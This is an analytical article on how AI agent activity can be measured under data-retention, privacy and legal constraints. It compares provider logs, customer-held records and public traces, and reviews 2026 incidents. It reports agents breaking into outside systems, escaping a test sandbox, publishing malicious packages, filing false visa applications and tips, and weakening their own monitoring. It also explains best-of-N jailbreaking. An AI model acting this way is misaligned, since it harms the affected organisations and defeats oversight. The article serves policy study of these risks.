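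Other attacks rely on repetition. In best-of-N jailbreaking, one of the threats listed in Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is about 95%. A filter that discards each request after checking it cannot connect the 300 requests to one another.

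Agents make this worse because they send long chains of requests and can divide work among themselves. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one agent delegated attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. Agents can also go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions one that keeps acting after being told to stop. If later requests don't include the order to stop, their tool calls may look normal.

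A system can detect a pattern across several requests only if it keeps records of the earlier ones. If an attacker makes two revealing requests 45 days apart, a system that keeps records for 30 days will never hold both at once. Keeping records longer would catch attackers who wait longer, but it would also mean storing more private material.

### What zero data retention leaves in storage

Zero data retention covers less than its name suggests, especially for agents. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, it covers tools that run on the customer's own machines, such as a command line or a text editor. It does not cover Anthropic's code execution tool, which runs programs on Anthropic's side and can leave data there for up to 30 days. It also does not cover Managed Agents when Anthropic hosts them, because the transcripts stay until the customer deletes them. A customer with a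 zero-retention contract can often still use these features, but the contract does not cover the data they involve.

By default, Anthropic keeps transcripts of some business sessions in Claude Code and Cowork for six years, unless zero retention applies. If its safety systems flag a chat or session, it may keep the content for up to two years, even for a customer with zero retention. It also keeps the results of its safety classifiers for such customers to enforce its usage policy.

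A provider could count irreversible actions in the same way. It could classify each tool call as it arrives, add the result to a running total and discard the content. At the end of the period, it would have both numbers the example trigger needs without having stored any conversations.

However, nobody could check those classifications afterwards or repeat them with a better classifier. Even if records were kept for 30 days, a reviewer at the end of the year could re-examine records from only about 8% of it. To measure the classifier's error rates properly, the provider would have to set aside a sample during the year, with the customers' permission.

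### From 30-day retention to customer-held records

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began requiring that conversations with Claude Fable 5 and its other most capable models be kept for 30 days, on every platform that offered them. By default, no employee could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could read them in certain cases, such as when automated systems had flagged them, and a tamper-proof log recorded each access. Consumer accounts were unaffected because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

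In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its data retention policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called it essential for detecting attacks spread over several requests. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data violated privacy frameworks and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR allows companies to store personal data if they have a legal basis and a defined purpose. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* more accurately describes retention by the provider as "awkward to sign off" under the GDPR.

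Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes customers' practical objections. Companies that add a vendor with access to sensitive data must notify their own customers and update contracts. Many also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, so they wanted their own cleared staff to review anything suspicious.

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions while the content stays on infrastructure the customer controls. In a second version, still in development at the time, OpenAI would store the content, encrypted with keys that its staff do not have. When the system finds a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only its category and severity. OpenAI can use that signal to decide whether to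 act against the customer, and the customer can share records if it wants to appeal.

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic announced on 1 September, lets customers keep usage records in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and the use of stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer, so a regulated company has to staff the alert queue itself, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*.

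| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where records sit | With Anthropic, or with the cloud host on Bedrock and Google's platform | With the customer, or encrypted at OpenAI | In the customer's cloud account |
| Who controls the keys | Anthropic or the cloud host by default; eligible customers can add their own | The customer | The customer |
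| What the system analyses | Up to 30 days of prompts and outputs | Related interactions | A rolling window of traffic |
| Who receives alerts | Anthropic, or AWS on Bedrock | The customer in full, OpenAI in outline | The customer |
| What the model provider learns | The content of flagged conversations that it stores itself | Category and severity | No content; Anthropic does not say whether it keeps a count |

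The last column describes the full version, with customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review. These are separate options, so some customers may choose only one or two.

Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero retention while it built the system. For those customers, it presumably could not monitor across requests, which it had called essential a few weeks earlier. On Amazon's Bedrock service, this exemption runs until 31 December 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

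Enterprise Frontier Safeguards entered public beta in November. Pogorelec reports that it is available directly from Anthropic and through Amazon and Google, with Microsoft's platform to follow. OpenAI planned to start its own rollout and publish a technical white paper in September, but neither the paper nor a launch announcement was easy to find in early December.

That paper would matter because the provider's automated system can read the records even when customers hold the keys. It has to read them to analyse them, so the promise that no employee sees them depends on how the system works and who can change it. In a conference talk, *Improving Safety with Privacy*, OpenAI engineer Sai Deep Tetali suggests using encryption and hardware that can prove how a system accessed the data, but lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges.

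### Whether the provider still has a figure to report

If Private Safety Processing works as described, OpenAI could publish a count of alerts by category and severity without learning what anyone wrote. It could also see which customers generated the most alerts.

What Anthropic keeps is less clear. Each alert under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is a "Safety Case", which contains no prompts or responses. Pogorelec reports that security teams can collect these cases from their own storage or through an API. Anthropic could probably count the cases its systems create, but it does not say whether it does, or whether it keeps classifier results under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards as it does under older zero-retention contracts. On Bedrock and in Google-managed deployments, the cloud host runs the safeguards, so it may be the only company able to produce a total count of cases.

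False alarms would distort a count of alerts even more than a count of irreversible calls, because serious misuse is probably much rarer. If 100 of 10 million sessions involved serious misuse, a system that caught 90 of them and flagged one harmless session in 10,000 would issue about 1,090 alerts, and only about 8% would be correct. Customers could investigate to learn which alerts were correct, but the provider would not know unless they reported back. A trigger based on confirmed misuse would therefore need figures from thousands of security teams, some of which might not want to admit that an employee or an agent had caused a problem.

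The example trigger needs a different number, because most irreversible actions are not misuse. The same automated system could supply it by classifying tool calls in the customer's storage and sending back two totals. But customers have agreed to safety monitoring, so they would probably have to accept new terms for this count, unless a law required it.

Leaving these customers out could change the result. Suppose 30% of a provider's tool calls come from customers that store their own records. If 1.6% of these customers' calls are irreversible, compared with 0.8% of the other calls, the overall share is 1.04%. The provider would report 0.8% and avoid a review that the rule required. Such a gap is plausible because these customers include banks and payment firms.

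Anthropic does not say how long its monitoring window is. The Stack reports that customers store the data under their own retention policies, and it is unclear whether a customer could delete records before the system has compared them. Anthropic also reserves the right to keep flagged content for up to two years "even with ZDR", which seems to conflict with its promise that customers hold the only copies, though that clause may have been written for the older contracts.

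Neither company says whether its system can compare records from different customers. If a criminal used stolen credentials from five companies and sent a fifth of an attack through each, analyzing each company's records separately might not reveal the attack. A signal that reached the provider could help connect the five parts, which is one advantage of OpenAI's design. Such a signal also helps when the customer is the offender, because an alert sent only to the customer would warn the offender that the activity had been detected.

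Cloud hosts sometimes keep only suspicious traffic. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps only the requests that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days. This protects more people's privacy than storing everything, but it could miss the attack in Houze's example, because the classifier might not flag either question.

### What courts and police can demand

Once records exist, people other than the provider can ask for them. The best-known demand came in a copyright lawsuit by *The New York Times* and other publishers against OpenAI. In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had chosen to delete. OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already saved for the case. The order did not affect API customers with zero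 data retention, because OpenAI kept no logs for them.

In a second order, issued in November 2025, Wang told OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed. OpenAI argued that almost all of the conversations were irrelevant and proposed searching for the relevant ones instead. District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in January 2026. Removing names does not fully protect users, since scientists were identified from Anthropic's interviews even after redaction.

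These orders also show that a court can override a deletion schedule. Anthropic's 30-day rule exempts data that the law requires the company to keep, so a court could extend retention from 30 days to several months. Users may not know about such an order when they write their messages.

Investigators usually ask for a named suspect's records, but in a reverse search they start with a prompt and ask who wrote it. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026) describes a US child-safety investigation in which a ChatGPT user told an undercover officer about specific prompts, which the government then used to seek the user's identity. Abdalla, a fellow at the Global Network Initiative, which brings together technology companies, academics and civil society groups, considers that request appropriately narrow but warns that authorities could misuse the technique without safeguards.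 For example, a request for everyone who had asked about a particular protest would expose many people not suspected of anything.

Public evidence on how often this happens is still limited, though the Global Network Initiative is preparing a report on legal demands for data from generative AI. Abdalla's account is clearer about what authorities could obtain. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, points out that agents connected to email, workplace messages or browsers may have access to private communications, screenshots and login credentials. The bakery owner's agent could have read her landlord's emails, so its records might include messages from someone who had never used Claude.

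If a customer such as a bank stores the records, a court would probably have to demand them from the bank rather than Anthropic, and the bank would know about the demand and could contest it. CX Today quotes Anthropic as promising privacy "the same as a zero data retention policy", but this is wrong when it comes to court demands, because Enterprise Frontier Safeguards creates a store of prompts that wouldn't exist under zero retention. That store may also give an employer a searchable record of what its staff asked an agent to do.

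### The case for keeping less and the case for keeping more

The civil-liberties case for keeping less data is that nobody can seize, leak or repurpose a record that no longer exists. Limits on access can fail or change, and data collected for one purpose can later be used for others. The Next Web reports that the surveillance company Flock Safety cut its retention period to seven days in August after dozens of cases of abuse by police. O'Shaughnessy argues that AI companies' choices about storage and product design largely determine what governments can obtain.

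The safety case for keeping more records is strongest for attacks spread over time. There is also some unusual commercial evidence for it, since Anthropic adopted a policy that it expected would lose it customers. Anthropic partly retreated three months later, but that does not show the policy was unnecessary, because Enterprise Frontier Safeguards still stores records and analyses them together. OpenAI accepts the same argument about patterns across interactions, so the two companies now disagree mainly about who should hold the records and receive the alerts.

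Privacy also reduces safety under both designs. When a system flags a harmless session, a person who reads it can correct the mistake. If only the customer's staff can read it, the provider has less evidence to improve the system. Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not use the customer-held data to train its classifiers.

A trigger based on totals requires much less data than either side is arguing about. A provider could keep monthly counts for years and delete most of the underlying content within weeks. It should not keep a permanent label for each account, such as "agent deleted files on 3 March", because police could search those labels even after the conversations were deleted. If the rule caps the number of calls counted per account, the provider would need a temporary tally for each account, but it could delete the tallies after calculating the total.

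Investigating a particular disaster requires more detail than monthly totals, which cannot show whether a user asked for a change. If logs are deleted after 30 days, a company that discovers 60 days later that an agent corrupted its records can no longer check the original instructions. The company could choose to keep its own agents' logs for longer, since it has the most to gain from an investigation and already knows much of what they contain.

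## Measuring agent use without the provider's logs

Agents leave traces outside their providers' logs. Their tools often come from public websites, their requests may pass through an intermediary, and the code they write may end up in a public project. Outsiders can count these traces without the provider's help, usually with little risk to users' privacy. But no outsider sees all of a provider's tool calls, so none can calculate what share of them are irreversible.

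### Published tools and their downloads

Many agents connect to outside software through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. To let agents use a calendar, for example, a developer writes a small program called an MCP server, which offers tools such as "list events" and "create event". Stein collected 73,338 possible servers for the UK AI Security Institute from GitHub, a website where developers share code, and from a registry called Smithery. 19,388 servers remained after Claude helped remove mislabelled entries. Two public software registries had monthly download counts for 3,854 of them.

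Server downloads rose from about 80,000 in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026. Tools that change something outside the agent accounted for 27% of downloads in November 2024 and 65% in February 2026. However, Stein treats each download of a server as one use of every tool on it. If a server has two tools for reading data and eight for changing it, 80% of its counted use would be for changing data, even if agents only used it to read. On one of the two registries, 13 servers account for 79% of downloads, so misclassifying a single popular server could noticeably change the trend.

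The counts leave out remote servers and the connectors built into products like Claude. They also record installations rather than use, so Stein concludes that they may mostly reflect what developers are trying out.

Public data on agent tools can still give early warning. An unofficial Google Calendar server appeared on GitHub in December 2024, months before Anthropic and OpenAI built calendar tools into their own products. The number of servers that can make payments grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. A central bank could use such a rise to decide which companies to question, and Stein did this work as part of a collaboration with the Bank of England. The privacy risk is close to zero, since the most personal data involved are the countries where people downloaded the tools.

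The method will become less informative as agents move to general-purpose tools, such as browser controls, whose names reveal little about what an agent does with them. General-purpose tools grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. Stein adds that the method will stop working if agents start writing their own tools as needed.

### Traffic through a routing service

OpenRouter sells access to hundreds of models from competing companies through one interface. It forwards each request to a company that hosts the chosen model, and records the number of tokens and whether the response ended in a tool call. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) uses these records to study more than 100 trillion tokens without access to any prompts or replies. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) extends the data to about two quadrillion tokens, which it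 estimates to be 2% of global use.

Responses that ended in a tool call, together with their prompts, made up 8.5% of OpenRouter's tokens in September 2025 and 76.8% a year later. Their token count grew about 200-fold, from 1.8 trillion to 371 trillion.

Token counts grow faster than the number of actions, though, because an agent typically resends the whole history of its task with each request. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, a 10-step task uses 110,000 tokens in total and a 20-step task uses 420,000, almost four times as many for twice the tool calls. The measure also treats all tools alike, so a file search counts as agent activity just as a payment does.

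A single platform's figures can also swing sharply. The agentic share jumped to 15.4% in May 2025 and fell back to 8.5% in June. A trigger set at 10% would have fired in May, five months before the share passed that level again and kept rising.

OpenRouter's customers are not typical either. The share of its tokens that went to closed models from the four leading US laboratories fell from 64% in January 2025 to 23% in July 2026, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Their traffic on OpenRouter still grew nearly fortyfold. A company that uses only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic, so an intermediary's customers are probably more likely to compare prices and switch models.

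The main privacy drawback is that another company handles the prompts. OpenRouter runs an automated classifier on about 0.25% of prompts and replies to find out what people use models for. The sample comes from users who agreed to this in return for a discount, and Aubakirova and colleagues received only the resulting categories. The classifier reads at most the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, while programming requests often exceed 20,000 tokens, so it may classify a coding task from roughly 1% of its text.

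### Signatures in public code

Coding agents often sign their work, for example by listing themselves as co-author of a commit (a change to the code) or by submitting changes from their own accounts. Developers also store instructions for agents in files with recognisable names. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, searched for these traces in 12,794 projects created after August 2025. They found traces in 72% of the projects and estimated that the true figure was about 76%. For 127,670 older projects, the range was 26–33%.

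The higher estimate comes from comparing two kinds of trace, agent files and signed commits. Agent files, or settings that keep them out of the public copy, appeared in 7,680 of the new projects. Another 1,510 had only signed commits, for a total of 9,190, or 72%. But only 73% of the projects with agent files also had signed commits, so some users evidently leave no signature. If signatures are equally common in projects without agent files, about 2,060 of those projects used agents, rather than 1,510, and the total rises to 76%. Even this is too low if people who keep agent files out of a project also tend to remove the signatures.

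Stein's data suggest that a lot of AI use leaves no such trace. In a sample of 197 projects, commercial software classified the documentation of 85 as mostly written by AI, but only 24 of those had traces of a coding agent. Some developers of the other 61 may have used an ordinary chatbot. OpenClaw, an agent available for free, works under the developer's own identity and leaves no public trace that analysts can attribute to it, according to Amplifying's *OpenClaw Foundation*. Yet it ranked ninth among coding applications on OpenRouter.

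The 72% does not describe software development in general, because the sample includes only public projects with at least 10 stars (a form of bookmark), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and many of the new projects are about AI agents. The measure is also poor at detecting a decline, because a project that tried an agent once keeps the signed commit in its history. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) gives the researchers' estimate for older projects in mid-October 2025 as 15–19%. Their estimate for the following April was 26–33%.

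These traces are already public, but researchers should publish only totals because they can be linked to individual developers. The larger problem is that the traces have limited relevance to the example trigger. Most of the agent activity GitHub records is easy to undo because GitHub keeps earlier versions of a project's code.

### How much of agent use is software work

Software is the one kind of work that almost every source measures, but the results range from about a tenth to nine-tenths.

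| What the source counts | Share for software |
|---|---|
| Tool calls on Anthropic's API | Nearly half |
| Published agent tools (Stein) | 67% |
| Uses of tools through Smithery (Stein) | About 80% |
| Downloads of MCP servers (Stein) | 90% |
| OpenRouter tokens, late 2025 (Aubakirova and colleagues) | More than 50% |
| OpenRouter tokens, June–October 2026 (Borri and colleagues) | 33% |
| OpenRouter requests, June–October 2026 (calculated from Borri and colleagues) | About 11% |

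Part of the gap between tool calls and downloads probably arises because developers often set up agents on fresh virtual machines, and each setup can count as a new download. If 100 programmers each install a tool nine times in a month, 100 office workers each install one once, and each person's agent makes 1,000 calls, the programmers account for 90% of the downloads but only half of the calls. Office workers who use a connector built into their chatbot would not appear in the downloads.

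The categories differ too. Stein classifies a tool by the occupation it seems to support and puts search tools under software and IT, even though an agent can use them to plan a holiday. Anthropic's classifier had information about what the agent was doing when it called the tool.

The OpenRouter figures cover chat as well as agents, and coding's share depends heavily on whether it is measured in tokens or requests. Coding made up a third of tokens but only about a ninth of requests, because a coding request used 61,007 tokens on average, compared with 9,477 for requests that were neither coding nor agent tasks. Coding's share of tokens was previously more than half, but the fall doesn't show that programming declined. The newer classifier has a separate category for agent tasks, such as carrying out a workflow, and some of those may involve software.

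A regulator that relied on downloads would conclude that only a tenth of agent use is outside software, but the share in Anthropic's logs is about half. Tool calls are better evidence of what agents do, though downloads can show earlier which new uses developers are preparing for.

### Product documents and business surveys

A regulator needs to know which agents exist before it can measure their use. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public sources, without testing them. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, so a regulator could start with those three companies and the cloud hosts that serve their models. The index describes products rather than users, so it poses almost no privacy risk but doesn't measure how much anyone uses the agents. Developers had published no information for 135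 of the 240 safety entries. When the researchers invited the companies to correct their entries, only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

Surveys can cover agent uses that leave no public trace. In a McKinsey survey from mid-2025 that Staufer and colleagues cite, 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents. That figure would include both companies that briefly tried one agent and companies that let agents run their payroll. Stein notes that surveys of users often fail to separate agents from chatbots, and that results can arrive months or years after a use begins. But a financial regulator can require banks to answer a survey, which makes surveys one of the few ways to learn about sensitive internal uses.

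An official survey would be more useful for a trigger if it asked about actions. For example, it could ask whether any software had sent messages, made payments or changed records in the past month without an employee approving each action. Managers could answer without knowing which products count as agents, though they might not know what their staff had installed. The answers would reveal business plans rather than private conversations, and a statistics office could publish only totals.

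### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

Most of these measures rely on traces that agents leave incidentally. Chan and colleagues proposed three ways to make agents more visible by design:

- An agent identifier is a marker on an agent's output, such as a line in its request to a website. It can show merely that some agent was involved, or point to a particular one and link to details about its developer and permissions.
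- Real-time monitoring checks actions as they happen and can pause a suspicious one. It doesn't require anyone to store the content, just as a messaging app can block a message without keeping a record of the chat.
- Activity logs store what went into and came out of an agent, so that investigators can later reconstruct what it did.

The table applies these ideas to three parties that can't see a provider's logs.

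| | Website | Payment company | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiers | Visits and bookings by agents | Payments by agents, and their share of all payments | National totals, if companies report them |
| Real-time monitoring | Sudden surges in agent requests | Agent payments paused for approval | Number of interventions, if companies report them |
| Activity logs | Agent bookings that customers later cancelled | Agent payments later refunded | The steps behind a particular incident, on request |

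A payment company would have better evidence than the model provider about whether payments can be reversed, because it has the refund records. However, it would measure agents' share of payments, so a regulator would need a different threshold from the 1% of tool calls in the example trigger.

Network companies, which carry traffic for many websites, could count the requests identified as coming from agents across all those sites without seeing any prompts. But they would learn which sites a person's agent visits, which can itself be sensitive. They would also be counting page requests rather than tasks, and an agent may load 50 pages to buy one train ticket.

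Companies have adopted these measures unevenly, and identifiers, which would help outsiders most, are the least adopted. Providers already monitor and log their own traffic, except where zero data retention allows otherwise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists monitoring for unusual behaviour and, "where appropriate", audit logs among the practices that companies deploying agents can use. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (2024) urged governments to support identifiers, and the signatures of coding agents are a simple version. But at the end of 2025, most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues examined did not by default tell users or third parties that they were AI.

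Developers also have a reason to drop voluntary identifiers if shops start blocking identified agents, so the count could fall while agent use rises. Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services instead refuse requests from agents that lack a trusted identifier. An agent might still get around this by using the website as a person would. The rule could also push people towards a few approved companies, some of which might keep far more data about them than necessary.

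### Agents on a user's own machine

Anyone can download an open-weight model, because its developer has published the trained parameters. If someone runs one on a laptop and connects it to their files and email, the prompts, replies and tool calls all stay on the laptop, and the developer learns at most that somebody downloaded the model. Aubakirova and colleagues point out that people often run small models locally, so OpenRouter can't see much of those models' use either.

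Many people, however, use open-weight models through a hosting company, which can keep logs like any other provider. These models accounted for about 48% of OpenRouter's tokens but only 15% of spending in mid-April 2026, according to *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026). A trigger that applied only to the developers of the best-known closed models would miss this traffic, even though someone has a record of it.

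What outsiders can observe of an agent on a laptop depends on what it does. Installing a public tool adds to the tool's download count, and changes to a public project may carry the agent's signature. A bank sees a payment, but can identify it as an agent's only if the agent says so or its behavior reveals it. Deleting a folder of family photographs may be irreversible, yet only a survey might record it, and only if the owner notices and answers honestly.

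Large deployments are harder to hide because they need a lot of computing power, which most businesses rent. Chan and colleagues suggest that the providers could identify these deployments and ask customers to show that they monitor or log their agents. They warn that a handful of companies dominate this market, so inspecting what customers run could amount to monitoring much of society. A regulator could limit the intrusion by asking only about the largest customers, but would then miss thousands of small agents on private machines.

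A regulator also cannot safely assume that hidden use grows in step with visible use. Borri and colleagues compared weekly growth in agentic tokens for open-weight and closed models on OpenRouter and found a correlation of 0.04. If the two grow almost independently on the same platform, a regulator is unlikely to be able to tell from a provider's logs how quickly people are taking up agents on their own machines.

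## What incidents show about how late governments learn what agents did

Agents that act on other organisations' systems leave records there, but the owners may not notice them. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which their agents had broken into outside systems or misused public websites. The two companies often found out weeks or months later, and some of the affected organisations learned of it only when OpenAI or Anthropic told them.

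### The Medicare breach

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The date comes from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

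OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute nine days after OpenAI sent the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 23 September, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

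The government agency therefore heard of the breach 83 days after it happened. OpenAI had known about it for at least 29 of those days. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company later acknowledged it should have done more to notify the government promptly.

OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had used to read parts of the portal's program files and settings, list other files and create a small test file. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or personal information. The email was worded like an ordinary tip about a software flaw, which may help explain why senior officials heard about it so late.

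### How one disclosure led to others

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* (Alspach, 2026) reports that Anthropic began checking its own cybersecurity tests two days later. On 30 July, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, which reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations.

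The models were doing exercises that required them to attack simulated targets. Anthropic had told them that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing partner, Irregular, had left them connected. One model got into a live company database. Another published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded, and a third scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Two of the three organisations did not know about the access until Anthropic contacted them, according to Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).

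Anthropic found a fourth case in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR. Its first search had missed some transcripts, including one in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into an outside system in January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the case.

The next disclosure involved the US government. An Anthropic test model had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August through a public form on the State Department's website. Anthropic discovered this in late September and told the department on 8 October, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A department official said that staff had processed none of the applications and that nobody had hacked the department's systems. Police in Philadelphia also reported receiving a false tip about a murder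 from an Anthropic model.

OpenAI also continued to publish cases and had disclosed 19 by 16 October, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026).

| Incident | What the agent was being used for | Event | Company found it | Organisation told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Internal training | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September |
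| Three organisations (Anthropic) | Cybersecurity tests | Before late July | 23–30 July | By 30 July | 30 July |
| Fourth organisation (Anthropic) | Cybersecurity test | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September |
| Visa applications (Anthropic) | Testing or internal use | May and August | Late September | 8 October | 9 October |

In the cases with known dates, companies took longer to discover the incident than to notify the government afterward, except perhaps for the latest of the August visa applications, which Anthropic could have found within a few weeks. If OpenAI had emailed Services Australia on the day it recorded the Medicare breach, the agency could still have learned of it nearly eight weeks late. For the May visa application, immediate notice would have shortened a delay of more than four months by about two weeks.

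### Why statistics on customer use would have missed them

None of the cases in the table involved a customer's agent. The Medicare breach came from a model that OpenAI used only internally and that lacked its public products' safeguards. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published the day after Anthropic contacted the State Department, covers only the company's own tests and its own use of Claude. The models that escaped into Hugging Face's systems were also being tested. Statistics on customer use, such as those from Clio or OpenAI Signals, would not have included any of these cases.

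The example trigger would not have caught these incidents even if it covered a company's internal agents. Twenty visa applications would add only 0.002 percentage points to the irreversible share of a million tool calls. Most of the Medicare breach might not have counted, because the agent mainly read files. A classifier could label those calls reversible because they changed nothing, even though nobody can undo the disclosure of non-public data.

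Combining internal and customer use could also hide a problem with customers' agents, because harmless calls from training simulations would lower the overall share of irreversible calls. A regulator would need separate figures for each.

Internal agents are easier to oversee in one way, because their logs usually contain less of the public's private information. An outside reviewer could read many of the transcripts without intruding on any customer's privacy. Some transcripts would still need protection, since they may contain employees' work or data that an agent took from someone else's system.

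Companies can search their internal transcripts freely, but privacy promises and deletion schedules limit what they can find in customers' records. The absence of customers' agents from the table therefore doesn't mean that they behave better. Anthropic found the January break-in about seven months after it happened. A provider with a 30-day retention rule would have deleted a customer's transcript by then, unless a safety system had flagged it.

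Some government bodies run agents themselves and so have their own logs. For example, the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident from its own testing of Claude Mythos 5. But a government that neither runs the agent nor notices what the agent did to a public website has to wait for the company to report it.

### What a list of incidents cannot show

These cases prove that agents can do such things, but they don't show how often agents do them. Anthropic's first search found three break-ins in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. Its later search found four in about 481 million, or one in 120 million. The second rate is roughly 2,600 times lower because the search included many transcripts from training and other kinds of test, not because the models had become safer.

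Neither rate would apply to customers' agents. In Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, the models were instructed to attack what they believed were simulated targets, and they ran without the safeguards of released models. The Medicare case is closer to ordinary use because the agent had a research task, but that agent also lacked the usual safeguards, and one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

The number of incidents that companies have missed is also unknown. In the larger search, an initial scan selected 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those and found the four known break-ins but no others of similar or greater severity. That is reassuring but does not rule out missed incidents. A search that misses half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, if it had an equal and independent chance of finding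 each one. Anthropic also knew about the four beforehand and may have designed the search with them in mind.

The result also depends on what counts as severe. A month later, Anthropic reported further cases that it considered much less serious, including some on federal, state and local government websites. Its models had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal real-world impact, but a police department that received a false murder tip might disagree.

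Agents have sometimes weakened the monitoring meant to record their actions, so even a thorough search of a company's logs could miss incidents.

The number of published cases is a poor basis for a trigger because it depends on how hard companies look for them. A threshold of ten reported incidents would trigger a review of a company that searched hundreds of millions of transcripts, but not of one that searched none. A regulator could reduce this problem by asking each company how many transcripts it had searched, from which kinds of use and by what method. Publication also lags behind the incidents. Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, but a chart by publication date would show a sudden rise in misbehavior in the second half of the year.

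### The White House reporting requirement

On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force announced that AI companies must "immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm. Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*, explains that the task force is named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. Until then, the administration's approach to AI had been voluntary, at least in name. Curi and colleagues, who published the full statement, report that the requirement applies to all AI companies.

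The legal basis for the reporting obligation is unclear. The task force called reporting "a critical national security obligation" but cited no statute or regulation, whereas state and EU incident-reporting rules rest on legislation. It mentioned a memorandum of understanding between the government and the leading US AI companies, which may not be legally enforceable and probably could not bind a company that never signed it. The task force warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification, but it specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

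The statement leaves out details that a company would need to comply. It doesn't define an incident, so a company might report a break-in but not an agent that used a link shortener to get around a limit. It also doesn't specify whether "immediately" is counted from the first suspicion or from the end of an investigation, or which office should receive the report. The Medicare email shows that a notice can sit unread if it goes to the wrong inbox.

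Publicity is another difficulty. The task force demanded "immediate and full transparency to the entities involved and the public". But Anthropic did not name the organisations in its report, partly because they had asked it not to and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public learned about the visa applications from a State Department official instead. A company could give the government the full details in confidence and publish a shorter account, but the task force's statement doesn't mention this option.

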